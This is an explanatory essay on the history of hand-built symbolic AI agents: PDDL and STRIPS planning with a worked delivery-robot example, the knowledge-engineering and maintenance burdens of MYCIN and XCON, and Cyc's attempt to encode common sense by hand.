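# Why hand-built symbolic agents with explicit goals gave way to learned systems

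## What an explicit-goal symbolic agent needs written by hand

An explicit-goal symbolic agent is a program that decides what to do by reasoning over a world model and an explicit goal, both written by people in a formal notation. The world model is a description of the world that the agent uses to predict what its actions will do. The goal states what should become true in that world, on a separate, readable line that someone can replace without rebuilding the rest of the agent. Much of early artificial intelligence research produced agents of this kind, from the robot planners of about 1970 to the expert systems of the 1980s, before programs that learn from data displaced them in most uses.

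The plainest example is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to the goal. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner written for research on a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that for many years afterwards, planning research frequently took its representation and reasoning methods from that program. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) put the same general scheme into a shared notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that planners could compete on identical problems.

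### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot works on a floor with three rooms in a row. An archway joins rooms 1 and 2, and a door joins rooms 2 and 3. Box 1 is in room 1. The robot and box 2 are in room 2, and the robot's gripper is empty. The robot can move, pick up boxes and put them down. Its goal is to have box 1 in room 3.

To give this to a planner, an author first declares the types of object (room, box, passage) and the predicates, which are named properties and relations that are true or false of given objects. Six predicates are enough here: `robot-in`, `in`, `holding`, `hand-empty`, `joins` and `open`. Then come the actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. In PDDL, moving looks like this:

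```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - room ?p - passage)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?from)
                     (joins ?p ?from ?to) (open ?p))
  :effect (and (robot-in ?to) (not (robot-in ?from))))
```

The question marks signal blanks that the planner fills with particular objects. The `pick-up` action requires an empty hand and a box in the robot's own room; it makes `holding` true, and makes `hand-empty` and the box's `in` fact false. The `put-down` action reverses this in whatever room the robot has reached. Together these declarations form a domain model, a symbolic world model for one area, and they stay the same for every job the robot gets. A second file holds the particular job:

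```
(:objects room1 room2 room3 - room
          box1 box2 - box   arch door1 - passage)
(:init (robot-in room2) (hand-empty)
       (in box1 room1) (in box2 room2)
       (joins arch room1 room2) (joins arch room2 room1)
       (joins door1 room2 room3) (joins door1 room3 room2)
       (open arch) (open door1))
(:goal (in box1 room3))
```

The English words are there for the human reader. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that predicates other than equality have no intrinsic meaning and get their meaning only from the actions that change them and the initial facts that mention them. If `in` were renamed `p17` throughout, the planner would return the same plan. The actions can also give a familiar word an odd sense. While this robot carries box 1, the box is in no room, because `pick-up` deletes its `in` fact and only `put-down` adds one back. No action here opens or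 shuts anything, so `open` never changes, whereas `in` and `robot-in` are fluents, facts whose truth can change as the robot acts.

### From goal to plan, and a different goal

STRIPS works largely backwards. It first uses a theorem prover to try to derive the goal from the initial facts. If the proof stalls, STRIPS treats the unfinished part as the "difference" between the current state and the goal, and searches for an action whose effects would let the proof continue. That action's preconditions become the next subgoal. STRIPS repeats this until it finds an action whose preconditions already hold, then applies that action to its model and resumes from the new state.

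On the delivery problem, "box 1 is in room 3" does not follow from the initial facts. Only `put-down` can make it true, and the robot must be holding box 1 and be in room 3 to put it down there. Holding the box requires a `pick-up`, and box 1 is in room 1, so the robot must get there by moving through the archway. The preconditions for that move hold at the start. The planner applies the move and the pick-up, then works on the remaining precondition, getting the robot to room 3, which takes two more moves.

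| Step | Action | Becomes false | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move from room 2 to room 1 | robot in room 2 | robot in room 1 |
| 2 | pick up box 1 | box 1 in room 1; hand empty | holding box 1 |
| 3 | move from room 1 to room 2 | robot in room 1 | robot in room 2 |
| 4 | move from room 2 to room 3 | robot in room 2 | robot in room 3 |
| 5 | put down box 1 | holding box 1 | box 1 in room 3; hand empty |

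If the planner had started with the subgoal "the robot is in room 3", it could have produced a seven-step plan in which the robot goes there empty-handed and then goes back for the box. STRIPS did something similar in one of its published tasks, where the robot had to turn on a light switch high on a wall. In its plan, the robot climbs onto a box, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch and climbs on again. Fikes and Nilsson said this happened because the search was strongly depth-first.

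Changing the goal line to `(:goal (in box2 room1))` makes the planner return three steps: pick up box 2, move to room 1, and put it down. The types, predicates, actions and initial facts stay the same. The 1971 demonstrations worked the same way. STRIPS used one initial model and one set of operators (the STRIPS term for action descriptions) to plan three tasks, changing only the goal formula: turning on the light switch, pushing three boxes together, and reaching a spot in another room. Each task took between 66 and 123 seconds of processor time to plan.

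The swap is this simple only if modellers keep goals out of the domain model, and they don't always do so. At a modelling competition in 2016, teams had to describe a dungeon game in which a hero who enters a monster's room unarmed dies. According to Chrpa and Vallati, in *Knowledge Engineering in Planning*, the competitors wrote the move action so that an unarmed hero cannot enter such a room. Planners handle models like that well because the dead ends are gone. But "stay alive" is a goal, and because it is now part of the action's preconditions, replacing it means rewriting the action.

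### What the author may leave out

The initial state above lists ten of the 32 facts that could be true with these objects and predicates. PDDL treats the other 22 as false under the closed-world assumption, which holds that any unlisted fact is false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) explains the assumption using an airline's records. If they contain no entry for Air Canada flight 103 linking Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not link them. The assumption is useful because it removes the need to list a domain's negative facts, which generally far outnumber the positive ones.

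Reiter points out that the rule presumes total knowledge of the domain, so the author cannot leave a fact unknown. If the author forgets the fact `(open door1)` in the delivery problem, the planner treats the door as shut rather than unknown, and since no action opens doors, it finds no plan. Partial knowledge causes a worse problem. Suppose the author knows and writes only that box 1 is in room 1 or room 2. Neither location follows from that statement alone, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter gives an abstract case of the same form. PDDL lets a domain declare an open world instead, but most planners support little beyond the STRIPS subset of the language.

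Another convention is to name only the relations an action affects and assume that all others persist, so nobody has to write that box 2 stays put while the robot carries box 1. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) adopted it in *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the published paper, to get around the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating, and reasoning efficiently about, what an action leaves unchanged.

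### Correct relative to the model

In PDDL, a solution to a problem with a stated goal is a series of actions that is feasible from the initial situation and leaves the goal true at the end. Both conditions are checked against the model, not the world. A plan is correct relative to the model if it reaches the goal whenever the model is accurate, even if it fails in practice because the model is wrong.

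That is a provable guarantee. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a computer-checked version of a theorem that Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1987: if the descriptions of the initial state and the operators are sound, then the agent can execute any plan the system accepts, and the predicted result holds. If someone shuts the door after the author has recorded it as open, the description is no longer sound. The five-step plan remains correct relative to the model, but the robot stops at step 4. The 1971 model could not represent this failure, because its operator for going through a door does not require the door to be open. The mismatch is more striking in the light-switch plan, because the robot that the Stanford researchers had at the time could neither climb boxes nor turn on light switches, as Fikes and Nilsson mention in a footnote.

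*Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) describes a procedure for checking whether a model is true of its application. The modeller fills in each action with particular objects, translates its preconditions and effects into statements about the real application, and confirms that whenever the preconditions hold, the action is possible and brings about the effects. Where the requirements exist only in informal documents or in experts' heads, this check relies on somebody's judgement rather than proof. By the paper's definitions, a model may contain a false action and still yield all the acceptable plans and no others, provided that action never interferes with the problems people need solved.

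### Expert systems and belief-desire-intention agents

A rule-based expert system derives a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, by applying if-then rules to the facts of a case. Its builders get these rules from human specialists. The system typically produces an answer, whereas a planner produces a course of action. A rule like "if the wheel does not turn and the motor is hot, suspect the bearing" doesn't have to describe how actions change the world.

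A belief-desire-intention agent keeps acting while its surroundings change. It stores beliefs (its information about the current state), desires (objectives, which may conflict) and intentions (the courses of action it has committed to). *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes working systems in which people write the plans in advance, each with a triggering event, a precondition and a body of actions and subgoals. The agent repeatedly reads new events, selects among the plans that fit, carries out a step, and drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve. One such system, OASIS, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once to sequence arriving aircraft, and in 1995 was undergoing trials on live radar data at Sydney airport. An aircraft can meet a given arrival time in many ways, but the system's developers wrote only the most fuel-efficient trajectories into its plans.

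A planner composes its own plans, so its author doesn't have to write them, but the machine has to search for them. A belief-desire-intention agent mostly selects from plans already written. Researchers were already divided over the two approaches in 1971, when some held that a robot should come with every procedure it would ever need. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any such set of procedures is finite, and that a robot facing a task just outside it needs some process for chaining known actions together. They conceded that the search would probably fail on a task far outside the set.

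Planners, expert systems and belief-desire-intention agents all need a person to write a vocabulary, facts in that vocabulary, and true statements about what follows from what.

### The hand-written parts

For a planner, the author's share looks like this:

| Part | Delivery robot | STRIPS tasks of 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Object types | 3 | 3 (box, door, light switch) |
| Predicates | 6 | 11 |
| Actions | 3 | 7 |
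| Initial facts | 10 | 29 formulas |
| Goal terms | any of the 6 predicates | any of the 11 predicates |

The table omits the search program because domain-independent planning keeps it separate from the domain model, so one planner can serve many domains. In practice the separation is incomplete, because someone usually has to write guidance for the planner too. PDDL expresses only what Ghallab and colleagues call the "physics" of a domain, and they add that most planners also need "advice" about which actions to use for which goals.

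Twenty-nine formulas and seven operators covered a corridor, four rooms, three boxes and a light switch. A hospital or a supply chain needs far more, and the usual explanations for the decline of hand-built agents each concern a different part of the work. People can supply and maintain such knowledge only slowly. Each action description must specify what the action leaves unchanged and everything it depends on. The model includes only the types and facts its author foresaw, and a goal can mention only what the predicates can express. Search also slows as the model grows. All of these burdens were real, but it is less clear which of them caused the decline, which came from the computers and methods of the time, and which would still constrain someone building such an agent today.

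## The cost of eliciting and maintaining expert knowledge

The researchers who described a robot's rooms and boxes in 1971 could see everything they had to write down, but the builders of an expert system usually depend on specialists for knowledge of a field they have never practised themselves. A group at Stanford University had this problem with DENDRAL, a program begun in the 1960s that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings. In its earliest version, according to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the group, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code. Memory was scarce, so the programmers included only the facts they expected to need. Test cases kept revealing elements and isotopes they had left out, and each one meant rewriting the code. Moving such facts into tables made them trivial to add, but someone still had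 to discover which ones were missing.

By 1970 the group was calling this a bottleneck. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck, as the field came to call it, is that a system's competence is limited by how quickly people can supply it with knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's leaders, turned dealing with this problem into a profession. His *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) describes a "knowledge engineer" who applies AI methods to problems that need an expert's knowledge, and it puts acquiring that knowledge first among the technical issues, ahead of representing it and reasoning with it. Knowledge engineering now covers eliciting, encoding, checking and maintaining the knowledge a symbolic system uses.

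### Rules, cases and corrections

MYCIN, which the Stanford group built in the 1970s, recommended drugs for meningitis and blood infections. Before anyone could write its rules, the engineer and the specialist had to agree on a vocabulary of things and properties to use in the rules. The group found this the hardest part. The engineer knows little about the subject, and the words a specialist uses with a novice are probably too coarse for expert work.

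In a 1974 session, a user typed a rule into MYCIN saying that if an organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and seems to have entered through the gut, it is a bacteroides with a certainty of 9 out of 10. MYCIN split "gram-negative rod" into the organism's stain and its shape, then printed the rule back for approval. It could split the term only because someone had already decided to treat stain and shape as separate properties.

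With a vocabulary in place, the work became a loop:

1. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer edits the rules.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that their answers still hold up.
4. If an old case has gone wrong, the two discuss it and return to step 1.
5. The specialist tries new cases until one goes wrong.
6. They return to step 1, or stop once a substantial number of cases has produced no problem.

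The group thought the loop was effective but blamed its slowness for much of the difficulty of building an expert system. In the early years, the programmers also spent a lot of time outside the loop extending the program, because specialists kept suggesting kinds of knowledge it had no way to use. To speed up the work, the group ran the old cases in overnight batches and wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a specialist trace a wrong answer back to the rules behind it. The infectious-disease specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS.

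The loop could produce a very good system. To test MYCIN, a physician who did not know how it worked picked ten patients with infectious meningitis. MYCIN prescribed for each of them, and so did five members of Stanford's medical faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a student. Eight outside specialists then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. MYCIN scored highest, at 65%. The faculty members scored between about 40% and 60%, the fellow 60%, the resident 45% and the student 30%. (The figures come from *Case Study*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides, which gives them as points out of 80, the number of judgements.) The trial covered only ten cases, and the judges rejected at least a third of everyone's prescriptions, so they evidently disagreed even with other specialists about good treatment.

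MYCIN never went into clinical use. It covered only two kinds of infection, each consultation required answering a long series of typed questions, and it ran on a research computer with no link to patients' records. Better hardware would have solved the last two problems, but covering the rest of infectious disease would have required more rounds of eliciting rules from experts and revising them.

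### What specialists leave out

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, let its customers choose their own components, so most machines it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 parts. Some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. Digital had failed three times to automate the checking of orders when John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978. His program, first called R1 and later XCON, was a set of if-then rules that completed an order and drew diagrams showing where each part should go.

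In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott describes how he wrote the rules. After several days with a Digital engineer who had already broken the task into subtasks, he took home two manuals and wrote about 250 rules, which configured simple orders correctly. From the program's mistakes on harder orders, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

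McDermott got most of those extra rules by showing specialists the program's output. When they objected to something, he asked what was wrong and what the program should have done. Each conversation usually gave him several rules, one for the mistake itself and others for related situations it reminded the specialist of. He came to think that specialists could supply this knowledge only when an error showed them what was missing. The specialists also misjudged when they had finished. For two of the subtasks, they swore they had told him everything, so he wrote fixed procedures instead of rules. They were wrong, and he later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

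An experienced person recognises what to do when a situation comes up, but a general question such as "how do you configure a computer?" brings no particular situation to mind, so even a careful and open specialist could give an incomplete answer. Engineers therefore developed ways of prompting specialists. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, recommend collecting five to ten test cases and watching experts solve them, because experts asked to describe their method may not describe what they do. The engineer then writes the method down and tries to solve a case by following the text literally, while the expert watches for missing steps. For Pride, a system that helped Xerox engineers design the paper paths inside copiers, this process produced more than 20 closely typed pages and over 100 pages of appendices before anyone wrote any code.

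Bobrow and colleagues also advise bringing in a second expert early. The team behind a system for interpreting oil-well measurements learned late in the project that the expert whose knowledge they had encoded worked very differently from several of his peers.

Other methods drew out the expert's vocabulary. In a repertory grid, an expert considers a few familiar examples at a time, says what makes some alike and others different, and then rates every example on each distinction. *Explicit problem-solving models* describes two programs, ETS and KSSO, that ran such sessions and looked for clusters in the results, and a third, KRITON, that combined interviews with text analysis. Such programs could suggest initial terms and relationships, but the exceptions that tripled the size of XCON still had to come from cases.

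### How small additions tangle a rule base

Engineers have to add expert knowledge piece by piece if specialists reveal it one mistake at a time. The Stanford group considered it nearly impossible to keep a large body of expertise consistent when programmers code it by hand in small increments. They had hoped that separate rules would solve this by letting a specialist add one without reading the others. This helped less than they expected, because some specialists needed to see similar rules before deciding how much certainty to attach to a new one, and sometimes they had to know how the program would use it.

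A new rule can interfere with an existing one. Suppose a system has the rule "if the wheel does not turn and the motor is hot, suspect the bearing". After a case in which the fuse had blown, someone adds "if the wheel does not turn, the motor is hot and the fuse has blown, suspect the fuse". In the language that McDermott used, when two rules apply and one has all the other's conditions plus more, the more specific rule runs first. Its action may change the situation so that the older rule no longer applies. The system will now give the fuse as the cause even when a seized bearing overloaded the motor and blew the fuse. Neither rule looks wrong on its own, and the fault appears only if someone runs such a case.

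Automatic checks catch some of these clashes. EMYCIN, a general tool that the Stanford group derived from MYCIN, compared each new rule with the existing ones. It reported a contradiction when two rules had the same conditions but conflicting conclusions, and redundancy when one rule's conditions included all of another's and both reached the same conclusion. The fuse rule would pass both tests because its conditions and conclusion both differ from the bearing rule's.

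XCON's rules had become tangled within a year. When a new version of the rule language appeared in 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program from scratch in about four person-months. The new program had only 500 rules, although it could do more than the old one. They eliminated about 150 rules by merging duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying the method. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit was unavoidable in such a domain, that the result was likely to be convoluted and hard to read, and that XCON would probably need rewriting again. But he also reported that two large, unplanned extensions later that year required almost no changes to existing rules.

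### XCON at work

In late 1979 six specialists at Digital checked XCON's output on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and nearly all in details that human configurers did not work out in advance. Digital put the program to work in January 1980. Many people at the company expected it to get at least 90% of orders right before long, but between May and December staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If the first three were the system's own fault, XCON got about a quarter of the orders wrong. McDermott's explanation was that the 50 test orders had been a tiny sample of what customers could ask for.

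Some of the trouble came from knowledge that nobody had thought of as configuration knowledge. A main reason for building XCON was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July 1980 a plant manager complained that it did this. His plant assembled what it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so its assemblers could not use a diagram that included the added parts. The fix took about 50 more rules.

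The system got much better, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Bobrow and colleagues report that it configured over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 machines, the range it was built for. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the savings as $25 million a year, and Middlesex University repeats the figure. Neither source shows the calculation, but a large saving is plausible because Digital's customers paid after their machines were working, and a wrongly configured order could mean a long wait for parts.

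Digital needed a permanent organisation to keep XCON at that level. The group it formed in 1980 had 12 people: a manager, three to collect component data, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to fit it into the company's procedures. The program staff each needed about three months to learn the rule language. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee, says that the group needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Digital later trained people to maintain such systems through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

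### Half the rules every year

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 3,100 changed rules a year, or 12 per working day, and four times as many rules as the whole program contained when Digital first tested it. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its rules were becoming harder to change.

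| Date | Rules | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | After five months of specialists' corrections |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | After the rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | After new functions and error reports |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 machines made in the United States |
| 1986 | 3,500 | The more complicated PDP-11 family as well |
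| 1987 | 6,200 | Half the rules changing each year |

The jump between the last two rows is so large that the sources may not be counting the same things. The growth had more than one cause. Bobrow and colleagues report that of some 2,500 rules added after the first version, about half refined what XCON already did, 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% widened the task to include such things as laying out cables and arranging cabinets on the floor.

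Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the upkeep of XCON a "nightmare" and attribute much of the difficulty to rules whose purpose was not explicit. In one early XCON rule, the first condition is that the program is currently placing a certain kind of module, and the later ones concern the type of module and the number of free slots. The first condition controls when the rule fires and the others are facts about computers, but the language treated them all alike, so someone changing the rule years later had to work out which was which.

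RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit") required programmers to state which part of the task a rule belonged to and what role it played there, such as proposing the next action, rejecting one or carrying it out. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* had found that MYCIN's rules also left their structure and strategy unstated, and had argued that making these explicit would make the system easier to modify. Digital was still writing the RIME version of XCON when Soloway and colleagues assessed it, so they could judge only its potential. A better language could help a programmer find the right rule and foresee the effects of changing it, but programmers would still have to update the rules as Digital brought out new computers.

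### Building once and maintaining for years

People often blame the decline of expert systems on the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, calls it the main reason that such systems did not become ubiquitous. The page adds that businesses chose relational databases because tables of facts are much easier to build and maintain. Maintenance is a separate task that continues for as long as people use a system, after the one-time acquisition of enough knowledge to make it usable.

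XCON took far more work to maintain and extend than to get ready for use. McDermott put the initial work at a little under one person-year, but by 1986 Digital had spent more than 50 person-years on the system. Some of that work added new abilities, but these also came through repeated errors and corrections. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system, and warned that a system nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. A Xerox prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk unit became obsolete during a three-month pause in the project, when the company replaced the unit with one that was easy to repair.

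Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites an expert system that always needed one more essential change, and suggests that a knowledge base may never stop changing, even when its subject does. He argues that the field should shift its attention from acquiring knowledge to maintaining it. Maintenance labour was also expensive. *Developing maintainable expert systems using case-based reasoning* (1993) notes that updating the rules usually took both a knowledge engineer and a specialist, and that rule-based systems lacked the widely accepted maintenance techniques that ordinary software had.

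Many expert systems never reached their users, so maintenance cannot have been what stopped them. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) describe theirs as one of very few rule-based expert systems to have become operational. The difficulty of acquiring expert knowledge also limited what people attempted. Bobrow and colleagues advised choosing tasks that take an expert an hour or two and avoiding any that depend heavily on common sense, which they called a tar pit. The Cyc project was then setting out to encode common sense by hand.

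Most likely, people could build only the systems whose knowledge they could acquire, and they kept only those that were worth maintaining. Maintenance probably did more to limit adoption. One person-year is a modest price for a program that does a specialist's work, and many companies could have paid it, but far fewer had a problem valuable enough to support a permanent staff of trained rule-writers. Digital did, and by 1986 people were telling Bobrow and colleagues that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. However, figures as detailed as XCON's are rare, and there are few accounts of what abandoned prototypes cost.

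Any configuration system would carry some of this burden, because somebody has to tell it about new parts. The rest came from the tools of the time, which used flat lists of rules, left roles undocumented, and required a person to write another rule before the system could learn from a corrected order.

### The same work in planning

Somebody has to write a planner's domain model, and the stages are much the same as for writing rules to diagnose faults or place modules. In *Knowledge Engineering Tools in Planning* (2013), Shah, Chrpa and colleagues list them as acquiring, formulating, validating and maintaining planning knowledge. They modelled three real problems: calibrating machine tools, managing road accidents and controlling city traffic. These models are much denser than the delivery robot's. One action, for setting up a measuring instrument, has eleven conditions, while the robot's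 `move` has three.

The team compared three ways of writing such models by hand. In the first, a PDDL expert used a text editor. In the second, the modeller drew the diagrams that software engineers use, and a tool called itSIMPLE turned them into PDDL. In the third, the modeller used a tool called GIPO and first defined, in a special language, the states that each kind of object may be in.

| | Text editor | itSIMPLE | GIPO |
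|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a usable model | Similar to itSIMPLE | Similar to text editor | Considerably longer |
| Length of model | Shortest | About 10% longer | About twice as long |
| How errors come to light | Bad plans on toy problems | Mostly the same, though the diagrams prevent some | Consistency checks before any planner runs |
| Later changes | Easy for the author, hard for others | Easiest, using the diagrams as documentation | Hard for non-experts |

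Modellers using a text editor finished a first draft soonest, but the draft then needed a lot of testing. The tester runs a planner on a small problem, spots something wrong in the plan and adds a condition to prevent it, much as McDermott added rules after each complaint. Repeated often enough, this leaves the model with too many restrictions, as Shah and colleagues found was usually the case with hand-written models. Goals can also get into preconditions this way, as "stay alive" did in the dungeon game.

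The comparison rests on the team's own experience with three domains rather than a controlled trial. Two of the team had helped to develop GIPO, which makes their verdict on its slowness more believable. GIPO's checks found errors that testing might have missed, but they required the modeller to write down much more at the start. itSIMPLE could not read a model back in after someone had edited its output by hand, even slightly.

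None of the tools helped people document their models, so most modellers didn't, and changing a model a few months later was often hard. All three methods also required a specialist in some notation, who would usually know less about traffic or machine tools than the people who needed the plans. Researchers have since tried to shift some of this work to programs that learn domain models from data or generate them from text. In 2013, Shah and colleagues observed that many potential users avoided planning because the models were so hard to write, and chose easier methods even when these were less efficient.

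## Cyc and the attempt to encode common sense by hand

Each expert-system team had to collect its knowledge from scratch, because rules about one subject, such as module slots, were no use for another, such as treating meningitis. Cyc was an attempt to write down the ordinary facts that any adult knows but all these systems lacked, so that later builders could share them. Douglas Lenat left Stanford to start the project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American companies had founded because they feared Japanese competition. The project became a separate company, Cycorp, in January 1995.

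Cyc consists of a knowledge base of statements in a formal language and an inference engine that derives further statements from them. It has no goal of its own. Lenat wanted it to supply the background knowledge in other programs' world models, and he expected almost every application to run on top of it one day.

### Why Lenat thought people had to start it by hand

Lenat had already written two programs that made discoveries by themselves. The second, Eurisko, designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), Eurisko taught him that computers that don't know a lot can't learn a lot. He also blamed missing everyday knowledge for brittleness, the abrupt failure of programs on cases their builders had not foreseen. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the reasoning behind the project, which runs roughly as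 follows:

1. Programs fail outside their speciality because they lack everyday knowledge.
2. They cannot get that knowledge by reading, because understanding a text already requires it.
3. They cannot get it by learning from data either, because learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows.
4. People must therefore enter a critical mass by hand, which Lenat put at about a million axioms.
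5. From then on, the system can collect further knowledge by reading and learning, beginning in the mid-1990s.

The argument for the second step relies on ambiguous sentences. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" refers to the police, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Similarly, a pen in a box is for writing, but a pen with a box in it is probably an enclosure. Lenat held that word statistics could not resolve these ambiguities, but that a few facts about police, demonstrators, pens and boxes made them trivial to resolve.

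According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the original plan was to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, together with everything a reader would need to know to understand them. Most of the work turned out to be encoding this background knowledge, which Lenat called the "white space" of documents. It includes facts such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Reference books leave out such facts because stating them would confuse or insult the reader.

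None of the five steps establishes how big the critical mass has to be. A million was an estimate, so if learning failed to start there, Lenat could conclude that Cyc just needed more.

### What the team changed by 1995

At first each assertion (any statement in the knowledge base) had a numeric certainty factor, like the 9 out of 10 on MYCIN's rule about bacteroides. Because any two numbers can be compared, someone who gave a new rule 0.9998 implicitly ranked it against every other rule in the system, including thousands they had never read. Builders of expert systems had ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule take precedence over another. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

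Cyc's developers dropped the numbers except where they had real statistics. They made most assertions true by default, so the system accepts them unless something counts against them, and added explicit comparisons where needed, such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B". To answer a question, the engine collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

The second change dealt with assertions that hold only in some circumstances, such as "you can usually see people's noses", which is false in total darkness. The developers had originally put all assertions in one pool and worded each to depend as little as possible on circumstances. They later split the pool into contexts, also called microtheories, each with its own stated assumptions. The assertion about noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light and working eyes. When the engine imports it into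 another context, it attaches any assumptions that the two contexts don't share, so the assertion becomes "if there is light, you can usually see people's noses" and causes no contradiction in the dark. Contexts also let the knowledge base contain both "vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire".

By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of contexts, for such things as weddings, camping trips and driving a car. Whitten's *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (1996) credits them to Ramanathan Guha, the project's technical director from 1990 to 1994. With contexts, people don't have to write every assumption into every assertion, but they still have to choose the right context and state what it assumes. A later study of the research version found some contexts nested 50 levels deep, and Davis asked whether that was a feature or an oversight.

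Cyc's representation language also changed. It began with frames, records that list an object's properties in named slots. Frames are awkward for a relation among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"), for beliefs about other people's wishes, and for statements about other statements. The team moved to first-order predicate calculus, the standard formal logic of objects and relations, and added extensions for these cases. Inference in such an expressive language can be extremely slow. Lenat reports that the team gave up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will find every conclusion that follows from what it contains, and wrote special-purpose shortcuts for common kinds of question. So when Cyc fails to answer a question, it may lack the knowledge, or its engine may have failed to derive the answer from knowledge it has.

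### A million axioms, or 400,000

Lenat says that by November 1995, a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms, and the engine had inferred and stored millions more assertions. That is 10,000 axioms per person-year, or 40 per working day. McDermott had needed most of a person-year to write XCON's first 750 rules. Many of Cyc's axioms, such as "masons are builders", are much simpler than those rules, which probably explains most of the difference.

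Lenat's figure of a million is doubtful. In a text dated September 1995, Whitten gives about 400,000 "significant assertions", which would lower the rate to 4,000 per person-year. In 2002 Stanford Magazine put the total at 1.5 million and called this about three times the size of the version an outside expert had tried in 1994. That implies roughly 500,000 in 1994, much closer to Whitten's number than to Lenat's.

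The later totals come from Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project published online in 2025.

| Source | Assertions | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1995 | 1 million | 100 | not given |
| Whitten, 1995 | 400,000 "significant" | not given | not given |
| Stanford Magazine, 2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million |
| Liu, 2025 | 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million |

The later totals can't be used to work out how fast people wrote assertions. On these figures, Cyc gained 1,000 assertions per person-year between 1995 and 2002, and about 20,000 per person-year after that. The person-years include software development and work for customers, and both people and programs added assertions. In 2009, for instance, researchers enlarged the research version by about 30% with facts that a program had extracted from Wikipedia.

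It is also unclear what is being counted. Liu's abstract gives the figure as 30 million rules, but a passage from the same essay, quoted by Tsai (2025) in *Obituary for Cyc*, calls them assertions. Even a careful count would be a poor measure of how much Cyc contains. In Lenat's example of a thousand occupations, one general rule that unrelated occupations seldom overlap, plus a thousand statements like "surgeons are doctors", replaces a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons".

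### Soup, and other outside tests

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the few independent experts to query Cyc directly. In a short session in 1994, he found that it contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not the fact that people die without food. One short session is a small sample and a missing fact is easy to add, but finding such a basic gap so quickly reflects poorly on Cyc. Pratt thought the project's premise was wrong and that researchers should work on how machines reason with facts instead of supplying more of them. According to Stanford Magazine, Lenat replied that his critics suffered from "physics envy" and were looking for an equation of thought short enough to print on a T-shirt.

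Pratt's example can't settle their disagreement, because Cyc might have lacked the fact about food or might have contained facts from which the engine should have derived it. In 2016, Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who has long studied common-sense reasoning, proposed a way to tell these possibilities apart. Evaluators would take a sample of everyday inferences and check whether Cyc contained the knowledge each one required. If it did but the engine failed to draw the conclusion, they would determine whether its methods were too weak, it ran out of time, or it chose a wrong answer instead. If the knowledge was missing, they would measure how much work it took to add it without making other answers worse.

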